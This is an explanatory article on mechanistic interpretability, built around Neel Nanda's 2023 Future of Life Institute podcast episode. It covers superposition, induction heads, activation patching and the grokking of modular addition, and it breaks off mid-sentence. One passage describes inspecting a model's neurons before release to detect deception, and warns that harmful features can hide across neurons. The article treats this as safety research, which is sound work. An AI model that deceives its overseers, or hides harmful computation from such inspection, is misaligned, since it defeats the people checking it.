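# Neel Nanda on What Is Going On Inside Neural Networks (February 2023 episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast)

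## The conversation and the ideas it starts from

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which researchers take a neural network that already performs some task and try to work out, from the numbers inside it, which algorithm it has learned. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are set by an automatic procedure called training, rather than by a programmer. The finished network may therefore translate a letter well without its developers knowing the steps in between.

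Neel Nanda, who works in this field, explained it to a general audience in *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks* (2023), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode hosted by Gus Docker and released on 9 February. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies. The episode lasts an hour and five minutes, and two more with Nanda followed. *Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) came out a week later and covers the field's prospects and its use for safety. The third episode is a lightning round on subjects ranging from ageing to the settlement of Mars.

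Nanda studied pure mathematics at Cambridge, then spent a year on internships at different AI safety groups. He next joined the AI company Anthropic, where he worked under Chris Olah, who had earlier reverse-engineered networks that classify images. Nanda told Docker that Olah "basically founded the field", though he called the claim debatable. By the time of the recording he had left Anthropic and described himself as a "grant-supported independent researcher". Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended one of his grants, for $70,000.

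That arrangement was about to end. Five days before the episode appeared, AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, published a longer and more technical interview with Nanda. Its host, Daniel Filan, said that Nanda would soon join the language model interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Nanda now says in *About Me* that he runs DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In the AXRP interview, he also explained more fully several things that he simplified or skipped for Docker's listeners.

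### What a language model computes

A network's parameters are the numbers that are adjusted during training. They start random. The network receives an example and produces a guess, and the training procedure nudges every parameter slightly towards a value that would have given a better answer. After an enormous number of nudges, the network is good at the task, "by black magic", as Nanda put it. Inference means running the trained network, with its parameters fixed, to compute an output.

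Nanda drew this distinction because Docker wondered how anyone could experiment quickly on systems that need a supercomputer. Training is the slow and expensive part. Nanda estimated that OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took hundreds to thousands of specialised chips to train. Running it is much cheaper but still difficult, since an expensive chip of the time could hold perhaps 20 billion parameters. Interpretability research mostly needs only inference. While the network processes an input, it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, and a researcher can save all of them.

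Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the example Nanda gave Filan, "Eiffel Tower" splits into "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". In its basic training, the model learns only to predict the next token from the tokens so far. It outputs a list of scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is the constant *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these powers for all tokens. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the powers would be about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

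The design behind nearly all these models is the transformer. For every token position it keeps a running vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector begins as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions:

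h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + neurons(h′)

Here h is the running vector entering the layer and h″ is the vector passed to the next layer. After many layers, the final vector is the original encoding plus everything the components have added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, which the survey treats as a reweighting of the contributions.) Because the final vector is a sum and the logits are a linear function of it, a researcher can split the score for one token into each component's contribution. Nanda described this to Docker as a typical first step.

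Attention heads move information between positions. At the current token, a head assigns a weight to each token up to that point, with the weights adding up to one, and copies information from those positions in proportion to their weights. One set of the head's parameters determines these weights, and another determines what it copies. Information can travel only from earlier tokens to later ones. Neurons work on one position at a time. Each takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the running vector and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, the best known being ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the running vector. Nanda used 4,000 as an illustrative number of neurons in one layer.

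### Features and circuits

Docker asked whether a network that steers a car or a robot might be too complicated to interpret. Nanda answered by distinguishing features from circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network detects, such as "this word is a noun" or "this is the second word in Eiffel Tower". A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation, typically one that produces new features from earlier ones. Nanda gave the example of a model completing "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the next word should be a city and the text has just mentioned a big European landmark, the circuit in effect looks up the landmark's city, and the model predicts "Paris".

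On AXRP he described how this might happen. Attention heads copy the fragments "E", "iff" and "el" to the position of "Tower". Neurons there respond to the combination and write an "is in Paris" feature into the running vector. Later heads carry that feature to the end of the sentence, where it raises the logit of "Paris". The broad outline came from experiments by Kevin Meng and David Bau, whose evidence Nanda called "reasonably suggestive". The part about the neurons was his own prediction.

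Neither concept has a crisp definition. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls a feature "a fuzzy and non-rigorous idea" and explains it mostly by examples, such as a text being Python code or a Bible verse. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a structure in the space of activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. The causal condition is needed because a number in a network may go up whenever a noun appears without anything downstream using it. To test whether the network uses the number, researchers can change it and see whether the output changes.

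Nanda also used the distinction to explain which difficulty worried him more. He could accept circuits too complicated to follow, as long as the features going in and coming out made sense. Features that no human has a concept for would be much worse. He imagined a model trained on physics in the late 1800s that came to reason in terms of quantum mechanics, and doubted that he could reverse-engineer it. Docker liked the idea that people might have discovered quantum mechanics from such a model. Olah calls the general approach "microscope AI", which means training a model, never letting it act, and studying it for what it has learned about the world. Nanda called this a "romantic image" and expected that systems able to act would arrive first and be far more useful.

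### Brains, aliens and linear algebra

Docker suggested that finding the part of a network behind some behaviour is like finding the speech centre in a brain, and Nanda partly agreed. He thought "digital neuroscience" was a reasonable name for the work, but that people overstated the similarity between networks and brains. In a standard network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, whereas connections in the brain are sparse. A biological neuron either fires or does not, while in a network how strongly a neuron is active matters a great deal.

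He warned that he was no neuroscientist and might be wrong about this. The contrast in firing is probably the weaker of the two, since a real neuron can fire more or less often and the rate carries information, so its signal is also graded. The practical difference he went on to describe is beyond dispute. Studying a living brain means inserting electrodes, which puts the patient at risk and requires an ethics board's approval. A neural network is a computer program, so researchers can run it as often as they like, record every intermediate value, and overwrite five entries in a vector halfway through to see how the output changes. Most of the field's causal evidence comes from such edits.

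Nanda had also called a trained model an "alien organism", and Docker asked him about the word. Nanda said "alien" suggested something unknowable, but he thought networks are weird and still "fundamentally make sense given their constraints", which are very different from a person's. Programmers think in exact if-then rules, while a network multiplies and adds numbers that can take any value, so some algorithms are natural for it that would never occur to a person working by hand. For example, one small network that Nanda reverse-engineered does clock arithmetic by combining rotations of a circle. He stressed that he was talking only about how networks work. He considered whether a model has anything like inner experience a separate question, and he was not sure it meant anything.

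Nanda knew he was betting that networks make sense in this way. He told Docker that he could not yet tell the difference between "we aren't good enough" and "it's just impossible". He was most concerned that a model's sophisticated behaviour might turn out to be a soup of statistical correlations with no structure to find. A clever algorithm beyond his understanding worried him less, because better tools might expose its structure.

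### More features than neurons

Late in the conversation, Nanda imagined researchers examining a model's neurons before its release to check whether it was deceptive. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret this way because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. The leading explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions in the space of activations. The term does not appear in the Future of Life Institute transcript of this episode, but Nanda described superposition to Filan that month as a "core problem".

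A direction here is a pattern of values across the neurons. The network stores a feature by adding some amount of that feature's pattern to the activations, and reads it back by measuring how far the activations point along the pattern. If all the patterns are at right angles, the network can read each feature without interference from the others. But a space has room for only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions, so a space with 4,000 dimensions can hold only 4,000 of them.

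Three features can be stored in two dimensions as three arrows of length 1 that start at the centre of a circle and point 120 degrees apart. The overlap between any two (their dot product) is −0.5. Storing means adding up the arrows of the active features. Reading means taking the dot product of that sum with each arrow and setting negative results to zero.

| Active features | Readings before the cut | Readings after the cut |
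|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one feature active, the interference is entirely negative, so the cut removes it and the input comes back exactly. With two active, each reduces the other to half its true strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel completely. So the scheme works only when features are rarely active together.

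The triangle is better than storing only two of the three features if each feature is on less than a third of the time. Suppose each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability *p*, independently of the others. A pair of active features produces a squared error of 0.5 and all three together produce an error of 3, so the expected error of the triangle is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. Giving two features a dimension each and always guessing *p* for the third has an expected error of *p* − *p*². The two expected errors are equal at *p* = 1/3, and above that the triangle is worse. At *p* = 0.05 the triangle's error is about 0.004, against 0.048 for the alternative. Most features of language are rarer than that. Very few sentences, for example, are Bible verses or mention the Eiffel Tower.

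The experiments behind this picture come from Olah's group at Anthropic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. If x is the list and W the matrix of feature directions, the network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a list of adjustable offsets. They controlled how often each feature was zero and how much it counted towards the error.

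When the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the number it kept depended on how sparse the features were. When the features were nearly always active, it represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. For three features of equal importance and sparsity, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle in the example above.

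A version of the network without the ReLU never did any of this, and the mathematics explains why. In a purely linear network, every overlap between features, positive or negative, adds error, and this error always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. With a ReLU, negative overlap adds none whenever only one feature is active. The potential gain from superposition is also much greater in high dimensions than in a plane, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had therefore shown that superposition happens in some neural networks, and why, but they thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real ones.

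Later measurements on real language models give partial support. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of openly available models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They studied the matrix that converts the final running vector into logits. It holds one direction per token, so more than fifty thousand tokens have to share at most a few thousand dimensions. The models represented rare tokens as well as common ones, using overlapping directions, and the average squared overlap shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the width of the vector.

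This is good evidence that real models tolerate overlap on a large scale, but weaker evidence for the kind of superposition relevant to Nanda's discussion of neurons. Liu and colleagues treat tokens as the features, and tokens were bound to outnumber dimensions. Overlaps between random directions would also shrink in the same proportion, so the pattern need not reflect careful packing. The more relevant question is whether the concepts a model works with in its middle layers outnumber the dimensions available to them.

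*Representational Capacity*, a 2026 paper, argues that they do. Researchers have recovered millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose running vector has far fewer dimensions than that. The paper treats this as direct evidence of superposition, with the features necessarily almost at right angles. This argument assumes that the recovered features are the model's own. They came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into many rarely active parts, and Barez and colleagues point out that such methods can produce interpretable features even where there is no superposition. They also cite a 2024 result that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. In November 2026 they concluded that superposition in large language models was still a hypothesis.

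A shortage of dimensions forces some features to overlap, but it doesn't force them to be nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps could be informative. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence, from a fairly small set of features that people had also rated for meaning, that related features line up with one another in ways that reflect the relation. Overlap in the triangle is pure noise that the network has to filter out, but some of the overlap in a real model may be useful. If so, a method that treats it all as interference would discard part of what the model has learned.

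Whichever account is right, the practical consequence for someone examining neurons is much the same. If a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons that also help represent other things, no single neuron will reveal it, and a neuron that looks harmless on a thousand test inputs may still contribute to something harmful. Nanda told Filan that researchers understood attention heads much better than neurons, partly because they can see directly which earlier tokens a head draws on. But he advised caution with attention heads too, because a head's weights must add up to one. Even a head that isn't needed must put its weight somewhere, and it often puts it on the first token. Given "The cat sat on the mat", a naive observer might conclude that the word "the" is especially important to the model.

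## How a language model continues repeated text

Suppose an article has mentioned Gus Docker and the name "Gus" comes up again. A language model will give "Docker" a high probability as the next token, even if that name never appeared in its training data. Nanda used this example on the Future of Life Institute podcast to explain induction heads, a "tiny circuit" that continues text the model has already seen in the same document. (For simplicity, each name here is one token.)

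The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. One head would not be enough, because the running vector at "Docker" at first encodes only "Docker". It has no information that "Gus" came just before, so a head at the second "Gus" would have nothing to match.

The previous-token head, in an earlier layer, supplies this information. At every position, it attends to the token immediately before and writes that token's identity into the running vector. The vector at the first "Docker" then encodes that this token is "Docker" and that the one before it was "Gus". At the second "Gus", the induction head, in a later layer, computes a query, a vector that in effect stands for "Gus". For each earlier position, it computes a key, which stands for the token before that position. The head attends most strongly to the first "Docker", where the dot product of query and key is largest.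 It copies that token's identity to the current position, which raises the logit of "Docker".

Nanda told Filan on AXRP that a single repeated word is weak evidence of what comes next, since a comma or "said" could just as well follow a name. The circuit is more useful for long repeats, such as a quoted forum post. A model that recognises a 30-token repeat after five tokens can easily predict the other 25. He also mentioned experiments by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a two-layer model. The model's induction heads did significantly better when they could match several recent tokens instead of only the last one, so the strict circuit is only part of what such heads do.

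The two heads can also be connected differently. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) saw signs that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the earlier head finds the previous "Gus" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. Because the parameters of large models are hard to analyse directly, they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens shown twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time, and its output must raise that token's logit.

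*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the attention half of this test. For a sequence of N tokens shown twice, a head's induction score is

I = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, the second B is at position 7, and the weight that counts is the one on position 3, the first C. A head that always puts all its weight in the right place scores 1.

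### Splitting a logit into contributions

Nanda's usual first step, splitting a token's logit into contributions, goes by the name of direct logit attribution. If h₀ is the encoding of the current token, h₁ to hₙ are the outputs of the components at the last position, and u is the vector that the model uses to read off the logit of "Docker", then

logit("Docker") ≈ u·h₀ + u·h₁ + … + u·hₙ

Each term is one component's contribution. The equation is approximate because of the rescaling step, which *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) treats as linear. Treating it as linear is reasonable if the researcher holds the scale fixed at its value in the run being studied.

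The numbers in this table are invented. "Smith" stands for a surname that the model might otherwise expect.

| Component | "Docker" | "Smith" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the second "Gus" | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Previous-token head | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Induction head | 6.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| All neurons | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| All other heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Total | 8.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

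The last column matters most, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A difference of 6 makes "Docker" about 400 times as likely as "Smith" (*e*⁶ ≈ 403).

Direct logit attribution attributes nearly all of the prediction to the induction head and none to the previous-token head, even though the prediction would fail without the previous-token head. The method sums only outputs at the last position, the second "Gus", while the previous-token head's useful output is at the first "Docker". At the second "Gus", the previous-token head writes the word that came just before, which has no bearing on the surname. The method finds components that affect the prediction directly but misses any that act only through a later component.

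### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching can reveal the missing head. It uses two prompts that differ in a key respect, for example a text containing "Gus Docker … Gus" and the same text with "Ned Docker … Gus". In the Ned text, nothing connects "Gus" with "Docker", so the logit difference might be −0.5 (these numbers are also invented). The researcher runs the model on the Gus text and saves its activations, then runs it on the Ned text but replaces the previous-token head's output at "Docker" with the saved one. The vector there now records that "Gus" came before, so the induction head attends to it and the logit difference rises to 5.5. The patching effect is the change in logit difference, here 6.0, even though the head's direct contribution was zero. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring logit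 differences partly because they also reveal components that make the right answer less likely.

The swap can also go the other way, from the Ned run into the Gus run, to see whether the prediction breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, and it tests whether an activation is necessary for a behaviour. They call the swap that restores the prediction denoising, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the second text were "Ned Smith … Ned". Pasting "Gus came before" onto "Smith" would not restore the prediction, because the induction head at the final "Ned" is matching against "Ned". Noising would still reveal the previous-token head's role, since pasting "Ned came before" onto "Docker" in the Gus text destroys the match.

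Path patching, a further variant, changes only what one component receives from another. If changing just the induction head's input from the previous-token head has the same effect as changing the previous-token head's output everywhere, the previous-token head affects the model's output through the induction head.

Ablation is cruder because zeroing a component removes everything it carries, including information unrelated to the question. Both methods can also understate a component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. In one case the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

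### The case made in 2022

Nanda told Docker that he had been "vaguely involved" in the Anthropic paper on induction heads, though the paper lists him as one of its three core research contributors. Olsson and colleagues claimed that induction heads form in transformers of every size they studied with more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters, and that these heads copy. They also offered a much broader hypothesis, that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning.

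In-context learning is a model's ability to use what is in its prompt without its parameters changing. Olsson and colleagues measured it through the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. They compared the average loss at the 50th token of a text with that at the 500th. The loss drops more between these points when the model gains more from context.

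They followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the drop grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. A drop of 0.4 means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times the probability, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", a mistake that induction heads should produce because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

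One-layer models, which can't chain two heads, showed no such change. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that each key could mix in information from the previous token, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With the new architecture, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence for its broad claim by type of model. The evidence is strong and causal for small models made only of attention heads, where ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. It is medium and causal for small models with neurons, and medium but only correlational for large models, because the paper has no ablations for its full-scale models. The paper also offers a rival explanation, that models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general,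 and induction heads are just one of several mechanisms that appear together. Nanda was less guarded on AXRP, where he said that "as far as we can tell" induction heads were the main mechanism.

### Copying and learning from examples

The narrow claim has held up well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top induction scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, against about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the single best head damaged copying in several of the models but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the neurons in the same layer damaged copying at least as much, so copying does not depend on the heads alone.

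Some heads copy meanings instead of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used patching to find heads that promote a whole multi-token word, and found little overlap between these and the heads that copy token by token. In Meta's Llama-2-7b, ablating the token-copying heads destroyed the model's ability to repeat nonsense but left translation intact, and ablating the word-copying heads did the reverse. When Llama-3-8b had to copy a Python loop with its top 32 token-copying heads ablated, it wrote an equivalent one-line expression. Translation evidently depends mostly on heads other than the token-copying ones, although Olsson and colleagues had supported their broad claim with induction heads that also translate.

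In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) ablated attention heads in pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models read long sequences made of blocks such as *a b c*, *b c a* and *c b a* in random order. Different tokens follow *c* in different blocks, so a head must attend to the token that followed *c* in an earlier block of the right kind. When the researchers set all induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest lost much of its accuracy. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little harm. This is good causal evidence that induction heads can do more than look up the last occurrence of a token. However, the sequences consist entirely of repetition, where induction heads should matter most.

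The same experiments suggest that the two-head account is incomplete. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Saanum and colleagues removed a head that attends to the previous token. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it no longer distinguished those in the right block from the others. Presumably other heads also supply the identity of the previous token.

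In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out how training could produce the circuit. Their simplified two-layer transformer reads pairs of items and labels and must give the label of a queried item. It has 28D² parameters, where D is the size of the vectors for items, labels and positions, but they proved that training moves it through only 19 dimensions. In experiments, only three of these mattered. One makes each label attend back to its item, one matches the query with that item, and one outputs the label found.

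These steps develop in reverse order. Untrained attention averages over the whole context, so its output already includes a little of the right label, and the output step can improve immediately. Matching helps only after that, and looking back develops last. The time until all three have developed grows with the square of N. The proofs assume that every parameter starts at zero, and the timing result also assumes that only those three quantities can change. Since the answer is always in the context, the theory explains how copying arises but can't show how much of in-context learning is copying.

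Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several worked examples, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", and the model answers "Cairo". The model can't copy this answer because it appears nowhere in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. They found the function vector heads by patching, which involved shuffling the answers in the examples, inserting a head's average output from intact prompts, and measuring how far this restored the right answer.

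In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function vector heads. Ablating induction heads initially lowered accuracy too, but some of those heads also scored highly as function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2 per cent of function vector heads, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as ablating random heads. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in most models. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using one name for two abilities. Model size also contributed, since both kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model.

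Induction heads could still be a step in the development of function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000, and many function vector heads had begun as induction heads. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the link by training two billion-parameter models, one in the usual way and one with a loss that ignored every token that completed an already seen pair, 31.7 per cent of the total. The second model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66 per cent lower, and the sudden change early in training disappeared.

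The altered model was still capable of few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that call for new answers, it averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples by chance. With such examples excluded, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary one 15.1. The accuracies are low, and one strongly matching head remained in the altered model, so induction may still contribute. But few-shot learning does not require many induction heads to form abruptly. Şahin and colleagues also recomputed Olsson and colleagues' measure using only tokens that copying could not predict, and the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared. The jump had mostly come from the model learning to copy, which makes it much weaker evidence for the broad claim.

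Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division of labour in newly trained models of about 3 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads hurt few-shot learning more, while removing induction heads did more to reduce how much prediction improved from early to late tokens. How much a model depends on induction heads is also partly a result of how its developers built it. A model that grew by duplicating its own layers and another that ran some of its layers twice both relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, for few-shot learning as well as for predicting later tokens. In the model that grew, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

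## How a small network learned to add by rotation

Nanda's most complete explanation of a network concerns one far smaller than any language model, which he and his colleagues trained only to do modular addition. This means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Modulo 12, numbers wrap round as on a clock, so 7 + 8 is 3. A person would add in the usual way and subtract 12 if the sum was 12 or more. Nanda explained on the Future of Life Institute podcast that the network treats numbers as rotations instead. A turn of seven twelfths of a circle followed by one of eight twelfths makes fifteen twelfths, which ends in the same place as three twelfths.

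Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the algorithm in full. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/n. The number a becomes the point on a circle with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Two trigonometric identities then give the point for the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

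Each possible answer c receives the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The cosine is largest when c is the right answer, because its angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers in the network's parameters, so the scoring step is linear.

For 7 + 8 modulo 12 with k = 1, each increase of 1 is a rotation of 30 degrees. The number 7 is at 210 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, −0.5), and 8 is at 240 degrees, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87). The identities give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is the point at 90 degrees and represents 3. The answer 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. Adding the scores from a second frequency, k = 5, with steps of 150 degrees, makes such an error much less likely.

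| Possible answer | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 and 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead over the best rival grows from 0.13 to 1, because the new circle puts 2 and 4 almost opposite 3.

### The evidence from the trained network

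Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested the network on the rest. The trained network relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in activation.

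A formula can fit well without describing anything the network depends on, so the researchers ran ablations that removed either parts of the formula or everything outside it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest had been mild noise. They did the same with the neurons' activations, which affect the logits almost entirely through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it from almost nothing to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

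This is strong evidence that the network needs the five frequencies and nothing else, but weaker evidence about how it gets from the two input points to the point for their sum.

### Grokking

The network answered all its training pairs correctly long before it could answer any others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data), then climbed to nearly 100 per cent at around epoch 10,000. This delayed success is called grokking, and it looks like a sudden discovery if you only track accuracy.

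Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they went back through training and measured how well it did on its training pairs with those frequencies removed. Up to epoch 1,400, removing them made little difference because the network was memorising. From then until epoch 9,400, removing them hurt performance more and more, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The network was building the rotation circuit but still giving wrong answers to unseen pairs. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 the memorised answers faded, and the test loss dropped only in this cleanup phase.

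Weight decay seems to drive the change. It is a penalty on large parameters, and with it the quantity that training minimises is

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the penalty favours the rotation circuit. A memorising circuit has to store every additional training pair, so it needs larger parameters as the data grow. A circuit that really adds works for new pairs at no extra cost. Above some critical amount of data it produces equally large logits from smaller parameters, and training gradually shifts towards it.

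The theory implied that a network which had already grokked should go back to memorising if training continued on too few examples. Varma and colleagues tried this, and the network's test accuracy collapsed. They also predicted that networks trained on close to the critical number of examples might improve late but only partly, and one such network stopped at 83 per cent. Nobody had reported either effect before, which makes the theory much more convincing than an explanation fitted to known results.

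*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) presents evidence that the useful structure can exist even in networks that never generalise. The researchers trained networks on data with many wrong labels, and these scored 0.40 per cent. They then took the timing of the waves in those networks' parameters and used it to build idealised networks, which scored 95.8 per cent. Some of that success must come from the idealised form, which the researchers supplied, but they could not have recovered the right timing from a network that had only memorised its training data.

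### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda's algorithm the Clock and argued that similar networks often use a different one. The Clock has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information it copies by a weight that depends on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 59 with constant attention weights, which rule out this multiplication, and it still learned the task.

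Their explanation is that it averages the two input points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on the line through the centre at angle w(a + b)/2, so its direction identifies the sum. They called this the Pizza algorithm because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. The score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. With steps of 30 degrees, this distance is 0.97 for 7 + 8 but only 0.26 for 4 + 11, even though both sums have the same answer. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the midpoint is the centre and gives no information about the answer, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Clock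 formula about 75 per cent.

Two later papers reject the division. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, examined networks of one to four layers, with and without attention. In all of them, the typical first-layer neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b before applying the ReLU. They interpret this as a loose version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a modular sum into smaller ones. For instance, 7 + 8 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 and remainder 0 when divided by 3. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, only 3 leaves both remainders. A network's frequencies rarely divide the modulus exactly, so each neuron picks out a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is where the groups overlap. The number of frequencies the networks learned grew only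 with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped the neurons that share a frequency and studied the shape that each group's inputs form over all pairs. A Clock should give a circle, and a Pizza a filled disc. They found the disc in networks with constant attention and in networks with ordinary attention, including a "Clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". That may be too broad, because they trained their own networks on 90 per cent of the pairs, with far weaker weight decay than Nanda used. But those differences don't easily explain the disc in the published Clock network.

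It may seem odd that neurons which only add waves can end up with Nanda's score. Suppose a neuron shifts both waves by the same angle φ, its phase. Its input is then

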